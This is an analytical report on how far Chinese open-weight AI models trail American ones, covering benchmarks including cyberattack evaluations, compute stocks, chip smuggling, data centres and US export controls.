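CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a public programming test, SWE-Bench Verified, and a private one, PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 42 percent on PortBench, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87 and 61 percent. The gap in points is larger on PortBench, but Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one. These ratios are rough because PortBench gives partial credit, but the apparent penalty for unseen tasks depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison.

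### Cyber skills

Governments test cyber skills more closely than most others, because an open-weight model that can attack computer systems remains available to anyone who has downloaded it. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

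The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the evidence is weakest for the hardest work.

The higher figure comes from a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a model must carry out a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks.

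AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 the same month. NIST reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The joint assessment did not name the leading American models, but *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives their average as 76.2 percent.

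K3's 32 percent on ExploitBench came entirely from credit for intermediate stages. It never reached the final stage, at which an attacker takes control of the target, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on 20 tasks on average. With so few tasks, K3's true success rate at the final stage could still be as high as about 7 percent. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment earlier in July, two older American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had overall scores of 41 and 38 percent. K3 was thus far behind the newest American models but not far behind GPT-5.5, which was about three months old.

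On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. One success is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that an open-weight model can sometimes finish such an attack without help. The network has no active defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so the result applies to small, weakly protected systems. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, so customers of those models get less help with attacks than the scores suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

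The private security firm Irregular reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had seen solve any of its multi-stage scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which requires original research on real software.

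Both Chinese and American models have since advanced. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Claude Mythos 5 and matched it on three better-protected networks, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved Zero Energy, which it calls its hardest network, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A steady gap of four or five months can therefore mean a large difference in capability if American models have improved sharply in that time.

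### Advanced mathematics and abstract puzzles

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, grouped into tiers of increasing difficulty. Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reports that in early 2026 Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on the first three tiers, and that the gap was more obvious on harder problems. K3 did not close the gap, scoring 39 percent on the fourth tier. scaling01 notes that it also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

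OpenAI's access to the problems could have inflated its own models' scores. But The Decoder reports that Anthropic's models are among those that scored close to 90 percent, and Anthropic did not fund the benchmark and is not known to have had such access. K3's result also contrasts with Chinese models' near-perfect scores on competition mathematics, which is meant for high-school students and has become too easy to show differences between the leading models.

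ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The ARC Prize Foundation scores models on 120 "semi-private" tasks from the second version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, warns that these tasks carry some risk of leaking, because testers have sent them to commercial AI services.

K3 scored 60 percent on them in July 2026, a record for open-weight models at the time. Opus 4.6, which is more than five months older, had already scored 63 percent in CAISI's test. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had reached 78 percent by October, according to ARC Prize. GPT-5.5, which CAISI put at 79 percent, came out in April, so the gap was still about six months or more. The best American models now score about 95 percent, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

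ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments whose rules a model has to discover. V4.1-Flash scored 5.8 percent, while the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 97 and 100 percent. This is the widest gap on any of these tests, but it opened very recently. GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8 percent in July, and GPT-6 scored almost 100 percent in September. V4.1-Flash came out in October, so it could be as little as three months behind. Nobody can tell from these scores how long Chinese developers will need to make the same jump. V4.1-Flash is also the smallest model in its family, and ARC Prize lists no score for Kimi K3. Some American developers are just as far behind, including Meta, whose Muse Spark Open scored 0.4 percent.

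### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an American nonprofit that tests how well AI works on its own, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long human experts take on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50 percent time horizon and explains that it measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them.

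In mid-2025, METR estimated the horizon of DeepSeek's updated R1 at 31 minutes. That put it between a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released seven months earlier, at 29 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, released almost six months earlier, at 39 minutes. R1's horizon could have been anywhere from 13 to 64 minutes, which would mean a lag of about eleven months at the low end and six weeks at the high end. Part of the error is common to all the models because they attempted many of the same tasks, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that range suggests.

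Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, had a horizon of 58 minutes. That falls between the nearest American models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54 minutes) and OpenAI's o4-mini (78 minutes), and puts it seven to eight months behind. Kimi K2 Thinking is the last Chinese model in METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026. METR has limited staff, and for each open-weight model it needs a reliable hosting company that will not store METR's private tasks, so the missing results do not mean that later Chinese models performed badly. American models have come close to the limit of the test, which METR considers unreliable above 16 hours.

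Some of the difference may matter less in practice because Chinese models are cheap enough to run repeatedly. The forum user louismegatron argued from METR's older data that running a Chinese model twice would bring it close to its American rivals. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, it succeeds at least once in *n* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 50 percent chance becomes 75 percent with two attempts.

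But this only helps on tasks that the model sometimes solves. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If Chinese models behave similarly, extra attempts would help on only about a third of these tasks. The user also needs a way to recognize which attempt worked, which is easy when software has automatic tests but hard when a person has to judge a long report.

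### Explanations for weaker results on unseen tasks

The simplest explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions and their answers may have ended up in the training data. A contaminated model should do better on a benchmark's public questions than on equally hard private ones. ARC-AGI-2 has both kinds, and ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 solved just over half of the 120 public evaluation puzzles but scored 60 percent on the semi-private set. Partly solved puzzles may count differently in the two figures, but memorized answers should have produced the opposite pattern. This is evidence against contamination on ARC-AGI-2 only. To check other benchmarks, testers would need to write new questions of the same difficulty after a model's training had ended.

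Developers can also train models on the kinds of task that popular tests contain, without using the actual questions. New questions in a familiar format would not expose this, but an unfamiliar format might. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that K3's brittleness "smells" like tuning to benchmarks at the expense of broader ability. This is his impression rather than a measurement, and his company competes with Moonshot.

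The ARC results seem to give him little support, because GPT-5.6 fell further than V4.1-Flash on the new format. V4.1-Flash dropped from 78 percent on the older puzzles to 6 percent, and in July GPT-5.6 dropped from 93 percent to 8. Anthropic's security researchers also have evidence against tuning as the main explanation for cyber skills. Willison (2026) quotes their results on 100 tasks from an unpublished internal test, on which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 percent. Z.ai could not have prepared for those tasks, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to make GLM-5.3 look good. With so few successes, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

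A limit on tokens could hurt Chinese models more than American ones if the Chinese models need more text to reach the same answer. thezvi notes that Moonshot reported K3's results at maximum effort, which typically means many more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use on similar tests. At lower settings, K3's ARC-AGI-2 score fell to 55 percent (high effort) and 12 percent (low effort). When AISI raised the limit for its short cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million, on a larger set of tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American models as before, so token limits are unlikely to explain the cyber gap. They could still explain part of the gap on PortBench, for which CAISI allowed one million tokens by its own weighted count.

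The testers may have failed to get the best out of the models, which requires finding suitable prompts, tools and settings (called elicitation). METR spent only about one workday on each DeepSeek and Qwen model in 2025, less than on some earlier models, and AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, so a hosting fault is unlikely, but CAISI's standard agent software may still not suit GLM-5.2 on long programming tasks. Letting Z.ai's engineers set up the model for PortBench without seeing the questions would show how much elicitation affects its score.

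A real weakness in long and difficult work accounts for the cyber results better than any of these explanations. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. Irregular likewise thinks K3 falls short more in reliability over long operations than in basic security knowledge. AISI is more cautious, because a model may also stall when one particular step is too hard for it.

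There is evidence against a general weakness of this kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 at 1668 on its version of GDPval, a set of realistic office tasks, compared with 1600 for Opus 4.8 and 1760 for Fable 5. If K3 struggled with all demanding work, it should not have beaten Opus 4.8. The most important gap in this evidence is that neither K3 nor K3.1 Pro has a METR time horizon, which would help to separate task length from difficulty in a particular field.

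### The smallest and largest gaps

The table gives the backward-looking gap by skill. "At least" means an older American model had already passed the Chinese model's score, but an even older one might have too.

| Skill | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, judged by public vote | Kimi K3, July 2026 | None; K3 ranked first |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
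| Attacks on three newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | About 4 months |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 5 months |
| Attack on The Last Ones | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 7 months |
| Software tasks, by length | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 7 to 8 months |

K3 is the cleanest comparison because the same model ranked first in front-end coding and was at least seven months behind in advanced mathematics. A web page has to appeal to the person viewing it, whereas a FrontierMath answer has to be correct, and a mistake anywhere in a long argument can make it wrong.

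Results on cyber skills are similarly split. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, where models have to turn flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. Developers have an incentive to choose tests that flatter their models, so Z.ai's report that GLM-5.3 trails on ExploitBench is more convincing than its report of a narrow lead on CyberGym.

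## Chips, data centres and computing power

Compute gives analysts an earlier signal than test scores, because a company has to install chips months before it can release a model trained on them. It is also harder to game, since a company can't train on chips it doesn't have, whereas it can tune a model to a benchmark. But compute is an imperfect measure of progress, because two companies with the same chips can build models of very different quality, and much of China's stock of chips is hidden.

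Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's B300 is about 2.5. The unit does not account for memory, networking or software. Epoch AI thinks it overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of each chip's capacity idle.

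### China's share of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. The estimate comes mainly from customs records, which capture most advanced AI chips because almost all of them go through Taiwan for packaging (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has 18 percent of the chips by number, so the average chip there has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

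Epoch AI also works from chip sales, which it pieces together from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides those chips among their owners and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the share at about an eighth, or 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

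The estimates look contradictory, but they mostly count different things.

| What the estimate includes | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips | About 8% |
| All chips delivered to China since 2022, from customs and production data | About 10% |
| Chips in China, plus those that Chinese users reach through the cloud | About 12% |

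The share in the top row doubles when measured by electricity use, because Chinese-owned chips need more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes a figure of about 11 percent in gigawatts from Epoch AI's ownership data.

Both methods can be wrong, because customs records give a shipment's declared destination, which smugglers have a strong incentive to falsify, and earnings reports show who paid for a chip but not who uses it. For compute physically inside China, 10 percent is still the best single figure, since it uses the most recent data and doesn't depend on knowing who the buyers were.

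### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled in.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first used indictments and press investigations outside China, which describe missing or diverted chips equivalent to almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported.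 Epoch AI discounted these allegations for error, assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion, and reached a median estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents. The second method multiplied the estimated number of gray-market vendors in China by the volume each one sells, which gave 700,000.

The assumed detection rate matters most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 percent and based its central value partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two results overlap, but their ranges are so wide that some overlap was almost inevitable. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 when measured in number of chips rather than H100e, close to the more than 450,000 that *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites for 2024 and 2025.

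Trade statistics offer a rough check on chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the mismatch, although two customs offices can also classify the same shipment differently. Building permits are weaker evidence because they show only what developers hope to install. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved projects that named chips the developers could not legally buy.

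Rented compute is the hardest part to estimate. Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers without importing them, and American rules generally permitted this until November 2026. The chips appear in the host country's statistics, and data center operators seldom name their tenants. ChinaTalk's total is about 0.8 million H100e higher than Epoch AI's estimate for chips inside China. Rentals presumably explain some of the difference, but the two also disagree about smuggling. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how much compute China rents unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

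### The largest Chinese data centers

Satellite images let outsiders check some of these totals. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof shows roughly how much power the chips below can draw. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted and measured the cooling units at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips, and calculated that four other buildings could support 286 megawatts. Vapor above a tower and blurred, colored fan blades indicated which buildings were running.

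To estimate compute from power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had sold four months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) adds that only about 76 percent of the racks in the area are reportedly in use. The estimate for the three operating buildings is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with an interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

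The assumption about which chips a site contains is the weakest step in the estimate. *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. The power estimate barely changed, but Epoch AI had concluded that most of the chips were weaker models than it had first thought, many of them Nvidia H20s.

The largest Chinese site that Epoch AI has found is also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 123,000 H100e and tentatively names ByteDance as the user. The American figures for comparison come from Epoch AI's list of the world's data centers, and the third column is calculated by division.

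| Site | Compute (H100e) | Power for computing | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 |

Colossus 2 has 12 times the compute of the Ulanqab site, which is about two years behind. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in the world had 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and the compute of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Ulanqab to reach 388,000 H100e in late 2027.

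China may have larger sites that nobody outside the country has identified. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that figures for Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. The sites at Ulanqab, Horinger and Wuhu and the energy company Envision's campus together have computing power equivalent to only about 305,000 H100 chips, a small part of what China must have in total.

Announcements are a poor guide to how much computing power a site has running. In Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), Envision describes its campus as the site with the world's largest token output, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that it was running at 118 megawatts and 48,000 H100e in November. At the efficiency of the two Inner Mongolian sites in the table, the gigawatt reported in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers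 up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* would support about half a million H100e, more than half of Huawei's total output for 2026. Unless other Chinese chipmakers supplied many of the chips, the gigawatt is probably the power the site could eventually draw.

### Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, increasingly manufactures them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Each Ascend is much less powerful, so the gap in computing power is wider, at 880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or 6 percent at the upper end of the confidence interval.

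SMIC's best process in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The Taiwanese company TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. American rules keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects the twofold difference in density to last until 2030.

Outsiders also have to guess SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses pieces of silicon of about 4 square centimeters. About 45 percent of them would work if there were 0.2 defects per square centimeter, and about 20 percent if there were 0.4. SMIC doesn't publish *D*, so an estimate of output based on its wafer count could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The Ascend 950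 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 and less than its own predecessor, probably because Huawei shrank each piece of silicon from about 6.65 square centimeters to raise the yield.

Epoch AI largely avoids the yield problem by counting memory, which is scarcer than working silicon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Before a US ban in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese HBM, mostly from CXMT, will supply only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascends. Half of the 1.5 million will use ordinary, slower memory, which suits processing a model's input but not generating its output.

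Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This scenario is harsh, because chips with slower memory already add more than 1 percent in 2026. A more optimistic calculation, which assumes far larger Chinese memory plants, gives 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. By then, Nvidia will be making well over the roughly 100 million that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2028.

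Huawei compensates partly by connecting more chips. Its systems will link up to 8,192 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack. But traffic between distant chips has to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows the system. Even if the systems work well, buyers will have to wait for them. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a site that would need half of all the HBM-equipped Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects this year but would provide only about 80,000 H100 equivalents.

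### Money and electricity

Spending figures are easier to find than chip counts but harder to compare. Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers, or about $59 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, and the customs data suggest that most of it is American. But the Chinese plan may include some of what companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance would have spent anyway, and it leaves out the rest of their spending. A participant in the 2025 forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* said American companies invested four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

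The spending ratio understates the compute ratio, because a dollar buys less compute in China. Epoch AI's cost estimates work out to $68,000 per H100e in Ulanqab and $79,000 in Horinger, compared with $31,000 at Stargate Abilene. The forum participant also thought Huawei's systems were about half as cost-efficient as those American companies could buy. Spending four to five times as much, with each dollar buying twice the compute, gives eight to ten times the compute, not far from the customs-based ratio of about seven.

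China's clearest advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help China narrow the AI gap, while American developers struggle to connect new data centres to the grid. Inner Mongolia also offers cheap land and a cool climate. With enough power, a company can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. At Ulanqab's efficiency, matching the computing power of Colossus 2 would take about 2.6 gigawatts instead of 1.2.

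China could probably supply that much power, but not the chips to use it. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.7 times the compute that Huawei will produce in 2026. At the efficiency of the Inner Mongolian sites, Huawei's output for the year would use 1.6 to 1.8 gigawatts, less than Envision plans for a single campus. Abundant electricity therefore adds little to Chinese compute for now. It could matter far more after 2030 if China learns to make advanced lithography machines and American companies run short of power. For that reason, the same forum participant gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in the 2030s.

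### Why the gap between models is smaller

China's largest known cluster is about two years behind, while its best models are mostly four to eight months behind. Both can be true because the training run that produces a given model is only one of three things a developer uses compute for.

A single training run may need only a fraction of a large site. If an American company trained a model on a tenth of Colossus 2 for three months, the Ulanqab site could, on paper, do the same work in about three and a half months. Returns to compute also diminish, since each doubling tends to add a similar amount of capability, and a twelvefold disadvantage is between three and four doublings. Better algorithms and lessons from the leader's models can make up for some of that gap.

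The American company in this example can use the remaining nine-tenths of Colossus 2 to test nine other ideas at the same scale, while the Chinese company tests none. A shortage of compute for experiments may not affect the Chinese company's next model, especially if it can copy methods that others have already tested, but it should hold back a company that has to find new methods itself.

AI companies also use compute to serve users, which doesn't improve the model. Chinese developers may need less compute for this. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they probably have less paid use to support, although revenue understates their usage because their prices are low. Companies that publish their model weights can also leave some of the serving to others, who run the models on their own hardware.

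National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual developers because most of the world's AI compute doesn't belong to frontier developers or run their models. Much of America's 72 percent is used for other work, such as selecting advertisements, and a Chinese laboratory doesn't have to match that part. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so their share of the total is growing. As a result, the gap between the leading companies could widen even if the two countries' shares stayed the same.

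### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The US government had restricted sales to particular Chinese companies before 2022, including Huawei from 2019. In October 2022 it began restricting sales of whole classes of chips to China, and later restrictions mostly closed loopholes in the earlier ones.

| Date | US action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of all advanced chips with certain characteristics | Nvidia sells a compliant chip, the H800, on which DeepSeek trains V3 and R1 |
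| October 2023 | Tightens and widens the restrictions | Nvidia introduces the weaker H20 in 2024; smuggling grows |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Huawei draws on the stockpile |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | The *Financial Times* reports over $1 billion of smuggled chips in about three months |
| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restriction | China restricts H20 imports itself |
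| Early 2026 | Opens a licensing route for the stronger H200 | Nvidia prepares to export it |
| 19 November 2026 | Requires licenses for chips in data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | Too early to measure |

As a condition of H200 licenses, exporters have to show that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

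The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted the November rule to stop companies from getting around limits on physical shipments by renting compute remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license when a data center anywhere provides "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States, and gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls. Its effect will depend on how officials interpret "significant" and how many licenses they grant.

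The best indication of what is at stake comes from Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centers. This account is second-hand, and Moonshot has a reason to complain about the rule, but it also knows best how much compute it rents.

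The interval between releases differs from the lag behind American models, so a year between Moonshot's releases does not mean its models will be a year behind. Suppose each new Kimi model is five months behind at launch. With a release every six months, the newest Kimi would be 11 months behind just before its successor arrived, and eight months behind on average. With a release every twelve months, those figures would be 17 and 11 months. Doubling the interval would thus add three months to the average lag, even if every model were as competitive at launch as before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors.

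### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

The case that export controls constrain Chinese AI rests mainly on how much computing power China has. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen, by Epoch AI's count, and Huawei cannot make up the difference. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so such a sale would more than double the compute China had at the end of 2025. Using domestic chips has also delayed developers. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

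Opponents of the controls reply that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient and given Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tried to measure part of this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often programmers "forked" language-model projects (copied the code to build on it) in the weeks around major American policy announcements. Forks of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways of saving compute.

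The measured effect on forking is small, about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, and Jin and colleagues present it as an association. Chinese developers might have turned to open models and efficient methods anyway, because both are cheap. The number of forks also doesn't measure whether the resulting models are better. The study is reasonable evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers work on, but not that the change made up for the missing chips.

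There is evidence that Chinese developers are learning to use domestic hardware. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of new AI compute in China, at least on paper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a Huawei executive's broader claim in 2025 that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, but this is hard to reconcile with Huawei's output in 2026.

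The effect of renewed Nvidia sales on Huawei is less certain than either side suggests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that they would not hold Huawei back, because Huawei already sells all the chips it can make and Beijing can reserve part of the market for it. China's restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip support the second point. They also make it harder to estimate the effect of the American controls, because Beijing itself caused some of the chip shortage after July 2025.

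Efficiency gains don't cancel out a compute gap, because American companies can adopt the methods that Chinese developers publish, and the United States has about seven times as much compute to use with them. Export controls have most likely slowed Chinese developers on balance, leaving them with considerably less compute and somewhat better methods, though nobody has measured by how much.

Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot may help show how large the effect is. Z.ai has had no legal access to Nvidia's chips since January 2025, when the US government put it on a trade blacklist, whereas Moonshot could rent them abroad until last month. If Moonshot's releases now slow down while Z.ai's keep their pace, rented Nvidia chips helped Moonshot a good deal. If both continue as before, either Chinese developers are getting around the rule or they need those chips less than Moonshot fears.

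## Technical reports, training costs and distillation

DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other Chinese developers publish a technical report with each major model, usually along with the weights. Analysts use the reports to estimate how much compute a model took to train and how many of its methods are new. Both estimates help them forecast how Chinese developers would cope with a chip shortage or an American slowdown.

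### What papers and weights reveal

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters and see how its parts fit together. The weights can't be used to determine the training data, the number of chips or the hours they ran, so readers have to rely on what the company reports. Companies also withhold some of the most valuable material. 许 (2026) notes in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a 47-page report and some of the supporting software. It did not publish all of the training data, the training pipeline or the reward models, which grade a model's answers during training.

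The leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks, the "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. The parameters that a token passes through are called active parameters, and their number largely determines the cost of training. The total number of parameters mainly determines how much memory the model needs.

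### Estimating compute: DeepSeek V3

The usual estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

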